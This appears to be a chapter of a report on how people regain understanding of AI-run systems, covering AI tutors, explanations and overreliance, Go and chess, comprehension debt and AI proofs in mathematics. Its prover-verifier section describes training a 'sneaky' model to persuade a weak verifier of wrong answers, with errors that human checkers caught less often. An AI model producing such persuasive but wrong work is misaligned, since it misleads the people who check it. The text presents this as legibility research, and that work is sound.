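All of these trials taught material that people already understood. Former GRE examiners wrote the test questions, and Harvard's physicists knew the physics. Learners could rely on the tutor because people had checked, or could check, what it taught. After a burst, an AI tutor might have to explain an appeals system that no person has mastered, and its mistakes would be much harder to notice. The closest case in the trials is the Digital Tutor's security course, which did badly for lack of a single expert.

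A more relevant trial would take place in a benefits agency that had just replaced its rules and software. Researchers would randomly assign whole offices to one of three ways of studying, because colleagues teach one another. Staff in every office would get the same paid study time. Some offices would learn from manuals and colleagues, some would use an ordinary AI assistant, and some would use a tutor that made staff predict an outcome before it explained anything. The trial would need to last at least a year and include another change of rules halfway through, to see whether the staff could adapt.

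Staff would have to take the tests without AI, and the correct answers could not depend on a human expert. The agency could get these answers from a copy of the system loaded with old claims. Researchers would ask staff to predict the effect of a rule change, then make the change in the copy to see who was right. They could also plant faults in the copy and see who found them. With the staff's prior consent and a correction afterwards, they could have the tutor give a few false explanations to see whether people noticed.

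Such a trial could measure φ directly. Researchers would generate perhaps a thousand questions by altering the system's rules one at a time, then find out which questions nobody in an office could answer. If there were 600 of these at the start and staff could answer 60 a year later, φ would be 0.10 for that office. Counting the new questions each reform created would give the rate of change, λ.

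Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, if they assigned staff individually. If they assigned whole offices instead, and differences between offices accounted for 5 percent of the variation in scores, they would need roughly twice as many, or about 40 offices of 20 people in each group. A large national agency could manage this, but it should start with an ordinary reform, because in a fast burst it might replace the system again before the year was over.

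## Experiments on explanation: whether being told why produces understanding

A caseworker with no time for a course could still read a few sentences explaining each decision an AI makes. If those sentences taught her how the system works, she and her colleagues could regain much of their understanding during ordinary work.

Studies of explanations often mix up three outcomes. People may feel that they understand, make better decisions while they can see the explanation, or be able to predict and correct the system later without it. Only the third shows regained understanding, and researchers have tested it least.

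### Feeling that one understands

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure, in which participants first rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later studies found it in children and in experts.

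One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to pair a phone with it. A caseworker who can process any claim in the software might likewise overrate her knowledge of the payment rules. Learners are also especially likely to overestimate what they know just after someone explains it to them, according to research reviewed in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*.

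Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who rely on AI are prone to the same illusion. In experiments they cite, people rated their understanding of a phenomenon higher just because they had heard that scientists understood it, and students overestimated their knowledge after answering test questions with AI. Similarly, a scientist whose AI model predicts something accurately may believe that she can explain it. Researchers across a field could also shift towards questions that suit AI without noticing which questions they had stopped asking. Messeri and Crockett fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less", but they base this forecast on earlier psychology experiments and did not measure what scientists who use AI understand.

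Keil (2010) was more hopeful in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*. Scientists may have gaps in their understanding much as laypeople do, but science works because they learn to draw on what others understand. Relying on others in this way helps only as long as someone else does understand. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that researchers commit to predictions before they collect data, so that the data can prove them wrong.

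### Deciding with the explanation at hand

An explanation that leaves people overconfident could still be useful if it helped them catch an AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) compared early experiments in which explanations seemed to improve people's decisions. In those experiments, the AI did better alone than with a person, so people could have improved simply by agreeing with it more often.

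Bansal and colleagues tested explanations from AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Around 100 participants per group judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations did help people catch the AI's errors, perhaps because most of those errors were obvious.

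Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that fluent explanations from language models increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones, according to a review in *PaperTrail* (2026). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People corrected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

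One recent experiment had a better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of help on LSAT questions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

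Here the language model's explanations helped people use right answers and catch wrong ones, although people still missed more than half of the errors. Bansal and colleagues limited their LSAT explanations to two sentences, so a model's explanations may help simply by giving readers more to check against the question.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues offer a more general account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). People weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI that suggested the way out of a maze. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, people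 who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. Written directions such as "left, left, up" took more effort to follow and gave no such advantage. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

The principle has also held in a more realistic setting, where mistakes in explanations are seldom as visible as a line through a wall. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's claims about data. When each claim came with a link to the steps behind it, they believed correct claims more and incorrect ones less. Showing them the program code worked less well on incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to follow. By the same reasoning, if a refusal letter had given the date and amount of the disqualifying deposit, a South African applicant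 could have checked it in a minute. She would have learned little about her own case from a page on how the automated checks worked.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

If easy checking is what helps, developers could train models to make their work easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. A model they first trained only to get right answers became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on those of a less optimised model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

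The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. The verifier learns to score solutions by how likely they are to be correct. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it tries to convince the verifier of right answers, and in the sneaky role it tries to convince the verifier of wrong ones. The reward for a solution is

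R = (2c − 1)(2h − 1)V if V is above 0, and −1 otherwise

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, h is 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role, and V is the verifier's score minus the average for that batch of solutions. A helpful prover gains V by presenting a right answer convincingly and loses V by presenting a wrong one convincingly. The sneaky role reverses the signs. After each round, the researchers add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong one.

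Over several rounds the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably, until they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions. But the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for right answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at about 60 percent correct with the game and 80 percent without it. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed.

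The method needs problems with known answers, and it broke down when the verifier was far too weak or as large as the prover. The contractors only had to check solutions and were not asked to solve a similar problem afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether they understood more.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution, keeping the same answer, so that a small verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and 56.9 percent of the rewritten solutions were right. A model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test the results on people. Their method also requires only that the two final answers match, so the rewritten solution could be tidy but have little to do with how the solver reached its answer. Over-polished AI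 proofs raise a similar problem in mathematics.

Other researchers have two models argue at the time of answering. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 defended its answers to 513 very hard exam questions against challenges from Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 was right on 59.0 percent of the answers that the procedure classed as high-confidence and on 31.0 percent of the rest. The classification is a useful warning signal, but an official who relied on the high-confidence answers would still have been wrong about four times in ten. Using a person as the verifier adds another source of error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory behind these games assumes a verifier who carries out every check perfectly, whereas people can get even a prescribed check wrong.

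### Explanations that persuade without informing

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings, which rewards satisfying explanations whether or not they are true. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect that this makes explanations of wrong answers more convincing. They asked high school graduates to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the graduates could not solve the problems themselves.

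| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw an argument for the answer accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning, like the one-sided argument, is persuasive without being informative, but their figures do not support this. People who read the reasoning accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their accuracy was 60.4 percent, the same as for people who saw arguments on both sides. Each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers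 each, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They accepted the most wrong answers after reading the one-sided argument, yet they found it the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. They rated it helpful for this 83 percent of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the text the AI had produced while working on the problem helpful only 56.5 percent of the time.

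Training a model to explain itself does not solve this either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave such explanations to other AI models and asked them to predict how the first model would respond if the question changed. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled strong ones. Experienced people might do better or worse than the AI predictors.

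### Remedies tested on people

One remedy is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures that forced people to think first led them to accept fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but also fewer of its right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff would probably switch these measures off if they could.

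In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) measured how well people made decisions on their own, which is closer to learning. In their experiment, 628 people chose exercises to recommend. Some saw ordinary explanations of the AI's choice. Others saw why the AI had chosen that exercise over the one a person would probably have picked, and their own decisions improved more. For a benefits claim, the caseworker might read that she probably expected the claim to succeed because the deposit was a loan, but that the rule counts loans as income.

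Making people choose first and then contrasting the AI's choice with theirs had no detectable further effect on learning, and it left them feeling less competent and less in control. The experiment measured only short-term gains in skill at the task, not knowledge of how the AI works.

The evidence on competing explanations is mixed. Arguments for and against did well in Palod's small study, but in Bansal's larger one, explaining the two most likely answers was no better than explaining one. Results are also mixed for debate, in which two sides argue before a human judge. Kirchner and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate did not help judges who were short of time, and two later ones in which debate helped judges.

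Tests on altered cases are the best way to tell understanding from persuasion. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the procedure, known as counterfactual simulation. A person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts what the model would answer if the question were slightly different. The explanation's value is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

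An explanation that merely persuades people that the first answer was right should produce little or no gain.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran this test on people with 50 yes-or-no questions, each altered in seven ways. Participants had to predict GPT-4's answer, even if they thought it would be wrong. They predicted more accurately when they saw its explanations. When AI models took the same test, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger model already predicted well without them. Explanations may also help new caseworkers more than experienced ones. How much they help also depends on the subject. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped users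 predict how a model would summarise altered news stories, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

Hong and Roth's participants still had the explanation in front of them when they made their predictions. To test for regained understanding, researchers would have to take the explanation away, wait a few weeks and then ask about new cases. One of the few experiments that come close to this taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters, and is covered in the next section.

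A benefits office could run such a test cheaply because it could check the answers against a copy of its system, as in the proposed trial of AI tutors. For a month, half of its caseworkers would see the AI's decisions with explanations, and the other half would see only the decisions. Some weeks later, both groups would predict the AI's decisions on altered claims, such as one in which the deposit was half as large or came from the sale of a bicycle.

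## Players and programmers: learning from more capable machines

Professional Go and chess players train with programs far stronger than any person and then compete without them, so every tournament tests how much they have learned. Programmers, by contrast, can keep using AI, and their employers mostly want software that works.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. A year later anyone could download a program stronger than the best professional.

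Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have made instead. The quality of a move, in percentage points, was

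quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

The analysis covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI. The quality of those moves improved very little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. After 2016, these novel moves came earlier in the game and improved by 1.11 points, while ordinary moves improved by 0.60. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than a player's other moves at the same stage, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. These gains are larger than they seem, because professionals were already within a few points of the program.

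Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence never played before. Players replied better just after an opponent had departed from the program's choice, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 AI moves to the historical record so that copied moves would not count as new.

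Memorisation is therefore not the whole explanation, but ten years after AlphaGo, players who are better at predicting good moves and noticing bad ones still cannot always say why a move is good. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studies with KataGo every morning and says, "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," according to Fanatical Futurist (2026). An MIT Technology Review article, quoted in the forum post *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (towforce, 2026), reports that even the best players do not understand all of AI's moves. One professional said that learning from AI was less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling".

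They also find it hard to manage the positions the new style produces. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much fights on different parts of the board depend on one another in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as a network, placed test stones at random, and used KataGo to see which parts changed together. Their measure of tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when one move can affect many fights at once.

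Tension in professional Go games was stable from 1980 to 2007, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo. General improvement cannot explain the rise, since stronger players today have less tension in their games than weaker ones. AlphaGo cannot have started it either, because it began in about 2008, when Go programs were improving but still far below professional level. When the outcome is still open, people make more and more errors as the fights accumulate, while error rates seem to stay low for the engines that Cerioli and colleagues studied. Players have learned to enter positions like those that AI creates, but they still handle them less well than AI does. Staff in an office that adopted procedures designed by AI could likewise handle them less well than AI would.

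### Who gained most

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared the moves of 1,241 Go professionals before and after the first superhuman program became public in 2017. Before the release, their moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. From the release to the end of 2019, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a fall of about 30 percent. The improvement came mainly from fewer serious errors and a less severe worst mistake.

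That is slightly faster than the learning model's illustrative catch-up rate of a tenth of the gap each year. But the figure only measures professional players' skill at one game.

Younger professionals improved more than older ones. Players at every level gained, but the less skilled gained most from the program. Chess had shown a similar pattern earlier. Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI* (2023) used the staggered arrival of chess computers, which reached Western Europe in the late 1970s but the Soviet Union only in about 1989. Those computers were weaker than the best players, but they helped people who had few human opponents to train with. AI now seems to be widening access to Go training too, and Fanatical Futurist reports that more women are climbing the rankings as a result.

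The evidence on amateurs who can choose whether to study is less encouraging. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 people on Lichess, a free chess site where players can have a superhuman program analyze a finished game move by move. Players did this for only 15 percent of their games and were about twice as likely to do it after a win (21 percent) as after a loss (11 percent), although they could presumably have learned more from their losses.

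Players who used the analysis improved, but Riedl and Bogert conclude that this was because they were motivated, and that the analysis itself had no average effect. Better players used the analysis more, and more productively, so the gap in skill widened. The finding of no average effect depends on an indirect correction for motivation, based partly on whether a player had used the feature before, which may itself reflect motivation. Office staff are probably more like these amateurs than like Shin Jin-seo, since few of them would study an AI's decisions every morning.

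Riedl and Bogert's evidence that AI analysis makes players more alike is stronger, because it draws on 42 updates to the site that served as natural experiments. In Go, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that AI advanced professionals' knowledge while reducing its diversity. Less diversity is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can abandon old openings and all adopt the same new ones. Professionals who all learn from a single program may also pick up its blind spots, which nobody is then likely to notice.

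### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract new ideas from a program and teach them directly. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

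AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a second list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, they collected positions in which two versions of it, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared that continuation with ones it had rejected, and looked for the v that would

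minimise ‖v‖<sub>1</sub>, subject to v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t

z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> stands for the activations t steps into the chosen continuation, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for those at the same step of a rejected one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen continuation as at the same step of the rejected one. This suits plans that increase something, such as the activity of AlphaZero's pieces. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Keeping it small sets most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant detail.

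This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They then compared its progress with that of a copy trained on random positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

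Next they tested for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each v from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games, and then from patterns in the same number of positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27 percent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 percent of all candidates passed both tests. Even these might not be new to everyone, since a strong player could know an idea that seldom appears in recorded games.

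Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each was given three or four. For each concept, the player tried about four puzzles, studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and then tried four different puzzles. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

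| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the standard error must be at least 0.3 with that mix of rises and falls, so the result is less certain than it appears.

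The bigger weakness is that no grandmaster was taught with random positions for comparison, although the researchers had run that comparison with the AI student. The players may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think grandmasters are less prone to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. The study, which they describe as a proof of concept, also did not test whether the players remembered anything months later.

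One concept shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which exposes Black's king and lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, White quietly moves the queen to prepare a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. The researchers concede that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

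Players sometimes failed to learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a player who solved a puzzle before the lesson about valuing space over material but missed a similar one afterward. Some players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

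If the experiment's gains are real, people can learn to use at least some AI concepts that nobody has named, which partly answers the fear that such concepts might be beyond human reach. But the teachability test had already eliminated nearly all the candidate concepts, and the learners were among the best players in the world. A benefits office could not count on having such capable learners, and it would need to understand the rules that matter most, including those that are hard to teach.

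### Comprehension debt in software

Programmers call the understanding gap "comprehension debt". Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* (2026) defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. An online note, also called *Comprehension debt*, credits the term to Jason Gorman in 2025. The older term "technical debt" refers to shortcuts in the code that slow later work, so programmers notice it as they go. Comprehension debt is harder to notice because code can be clean and pass all its tests without anyone understanding it.

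The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) calls the same problem cognitive debt. Willison (2026) quotes Storey's point that AI may produce code that is easy to understand while the developers no longer know what the program is supposed to do or how to change it. Storey saw this happen to a team of students, who could not make a simple change because none of them could explain how the parts of their program fitted together.

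Programmers have always inherited code they did not write, and most large systems contain parts that nobody on the current team understands. But in the past, whoever wrote each part understood it at the time. TechRadar's *The rise of “comprehension debt” in the age of AI coding*, by the chief technology officer of Stack Overflow, argues that developers can now, for the first time, produce large amounts of working software without fully understanding it.

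Estimates of how much code this affects are poor. Roaming Pigs' *Vibe Coding's Dirty Secret*, a blog post updated in January 2026, cites an industry survey by Second Talent that put AI's share of all code at 41 percent. In the same survey, 63 percent of developers said they spent more time debugging AI's code than it would have taken to write it themselves. AI's share of code has probably risen since, and neither figure measures how much of the code people have read or understood. Shen and Tamkin's trial is better evidence. It found that programmers with an AI assistant learned less than those without one, but it tested them just after they finished a short task.

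Suppose a team can read and understand 1,000 lines of code a week while its AI agents add 5,000. After a 50-week working year, the debt would be 200,000 lines that nobody on the team understands. If the agents then stopped, the team would need another four years to catch up. It could save time by skipping the unimportant parts or having AI shorten the code, but it would have to know which parts were unimportant.

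Storey recommends requiring at least one person to understand each AI-written change fully before it goes into use. The team in the example would then have to limit its agents to 1,000 lines a week and lose most of the speed it wanted from AI. Storey also suggests recording why each change was made and holding regular sessions to rebuild the team's shared understanding. Roaming Pigs suggests checking whether developers can explain and modify the code, which is a better test than asking whether they have reviewed it.

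Software can also help people understand old code. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Stan Letovsky built a program that looked for familiar patterns in other programs and replaced each one with a reference to a shared library. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) explains that he wanted to make programs shorter and easier to understand, and suggests that the same approach could help with AI-written proofs. Today's language models can do much more, including explaining code in plain English. But shortening code or proofs this way helps only readers who already know the library's patterns, and AI may use patterns that have no name yet, as AlphaZero did.

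None of these remedies has a before-and-after score like the grandmasters'. Researchers could get one by adapting the trials proposed for benefits offices so that several teams of programmers study the same unfamiliar, AI-written system.

### Which case is closer to a public institution

| | Go and chess | Software | A benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | Change with every release | Change with new laws and policies |
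| Feedback | A program can rate every move at once | Tests catch some faults, and others appear months later | Often none unless a claimant appeals |
| What counts as success | Winning | Mostly agreed, though requirements can be wrong | Partly a political question |
| Reason to understand | Players must compete without AI | Weak while the software works | Weak for staff, stronger for claimants and courts |

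A benefits office is much more like software than like Go. It also runs on software, so any comprehension debt in its payment system would add to the gaps in its staff's knowledge of the rules. The results from Go and chess are best read as an upper limit on what an office could expect. Professionals had fixed rules, instant feedback and strong reasons to learn, and they still closed only about a third of the gap in the first few years.

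The office is worse off than a software company in two ways. Programmers can usually test a change on a copy and undo it if it fails, but a family that wrongly loses its income for three months cannot get those months back. And no program can rate a benefits decision the way KataGo rates a move, because people disagree about what the system should achieve. But claimants can appeal and courts can demand reasons, so the office faces outside pressure to explain its decisions, which a company may never face if its software works.

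An office could copy the ban on using AI during professional matches. Go players study AI's moves so closely because they have to play without it. Appeals referees might study AI's rulings as closely if they had to explain their own rulings at a hearing without AI, and if promotion depended on how well they did. This would slow the hearings, and some referees would learn to recite the AI's reasons, so the questions would have to include cases the AI had not already decided.

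People can lose motivation even in games. Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo. "I learned Go as an art," he told MIT Technology Review, adding that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. But Go professionals, unlike benefits staff, have spectators who still want to watch people play, so their income does not depend on being better than the machine.

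## Mathematics in 2026: how fast people came to understand AI proofs

In 2026 AI systems began to prove famous theorems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. Mathematics gives the clearest view of people trying to catch up, because mathematicians publish their results, computer checks and explanations openly, with dates. The events run from July to early December, so they cover only the first weeks of catching up.

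### From a proof to a textbook

Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, divides the work into five stages. Someone finds a proof (generation), someone confirms that it is correct (verification), and someone writes it up so that others can follow it (exposition). Editors, referees and other researchers then accept it and start using it (publication and acceptance). Finally, mathematicians work out the best version and put it in textbooks (canonicalisation).

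Tao reaches this list by asking what goes wrong if people stop at each point. If they ask only for solutions, they get many false proofs. If they also ask for the solutions to be checked, they can get correct proofs that nobody understands. This hardly mattered in the past, because a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually also invented a technique, explained it and trained students in it. AI can produce a solution without doing any of those other things.

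Tao predicts "proof indigestion", with a backlog at every stage. He expects proofs to pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and written proofs faster than volunteer referees can read them. Too many proofs will be published to work into textbooks. AI can help with the early stages, but getting a proof accepted takes other people's time.

Good writing from an AI could also make a proof harder to learn from. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. Tao learned Jean Bourgain's methods partly by struggling through Bourgain's papers. An AI's text may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and some of the field's tacit knowledge would then be lost.

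Tao recommends the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics as a starting point for a response. The declaration came out of a 2025 workshop and was published in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It holds that credit and responsibility stay with people, and its 23 recommendations include disclosing AI use, supplying formal proofs where feasible to help reviewers, and finding and crediting the earlier work behind a result.

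Tao adds his own rule that authors should not publish a result unless they can show they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk about it. By this standard, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has checked every step.

### How long the famous results took

For the best-known results of 2026, the first explanations came within days or weeks.

| Result | Announced | Computer check | First human explanation |
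|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 19–20 July | Not needed, because people can check it by hand | By 21 July |
| OpenAI's 377 results, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | Formal proofs came with about a third of them | Quasi-Riemann proof unpacked by 19 October |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Formal proof came with the announcement | Simpler proofs within days |
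| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 21 November | Partial guide on 21 November, full written proof by the end of the month |

The Jacobian conjecture was 87 years old. It concerned maps that use polynomial formulas to move every point of a space somewhere else. If such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, the conjecture said, then no two points can land on the same spot. Anthropic's Fable model found a map in three dimensions that breaks the rule. It sends the point (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

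u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A longer calculation shows that the stretching factor is −2 everywhere. The minus sign means that the map also reverses space, as a mirror does.

That settles the matter but doesn't show why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) points out that the factor could have been a polynomial with 1,330 coefficients, yet all but one of them vanish. Such a map has at most 360 coefficients to adjust, so the cancellation looks like a miracle. Somebody had already posted a geometric explanation online, and Tao rewrote it with less advanced geometry and fewer surprises, though a few remained. The whole discovery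 fits on three lines, which helped.

OpenAI's October results were a much bigger task. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 of them and singles out the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. It says that the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than √x. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeros of the zeta function (the points where the function equals zero), which determine the size of that error. All the zeros that matter lie in a strip from 0 to 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says they are all on the line at 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that they are all to the left of some fixed number below 1.

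Thirteen days after the announcement, number theorists had made sense of the quasi-Riemann proof and were starting to work out its consequences. They included Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't. Experts could follow it once they saw how it connected things they already knew, which counts against the fear that AI's discoveries will be beyond human comprehension, at least in this case.

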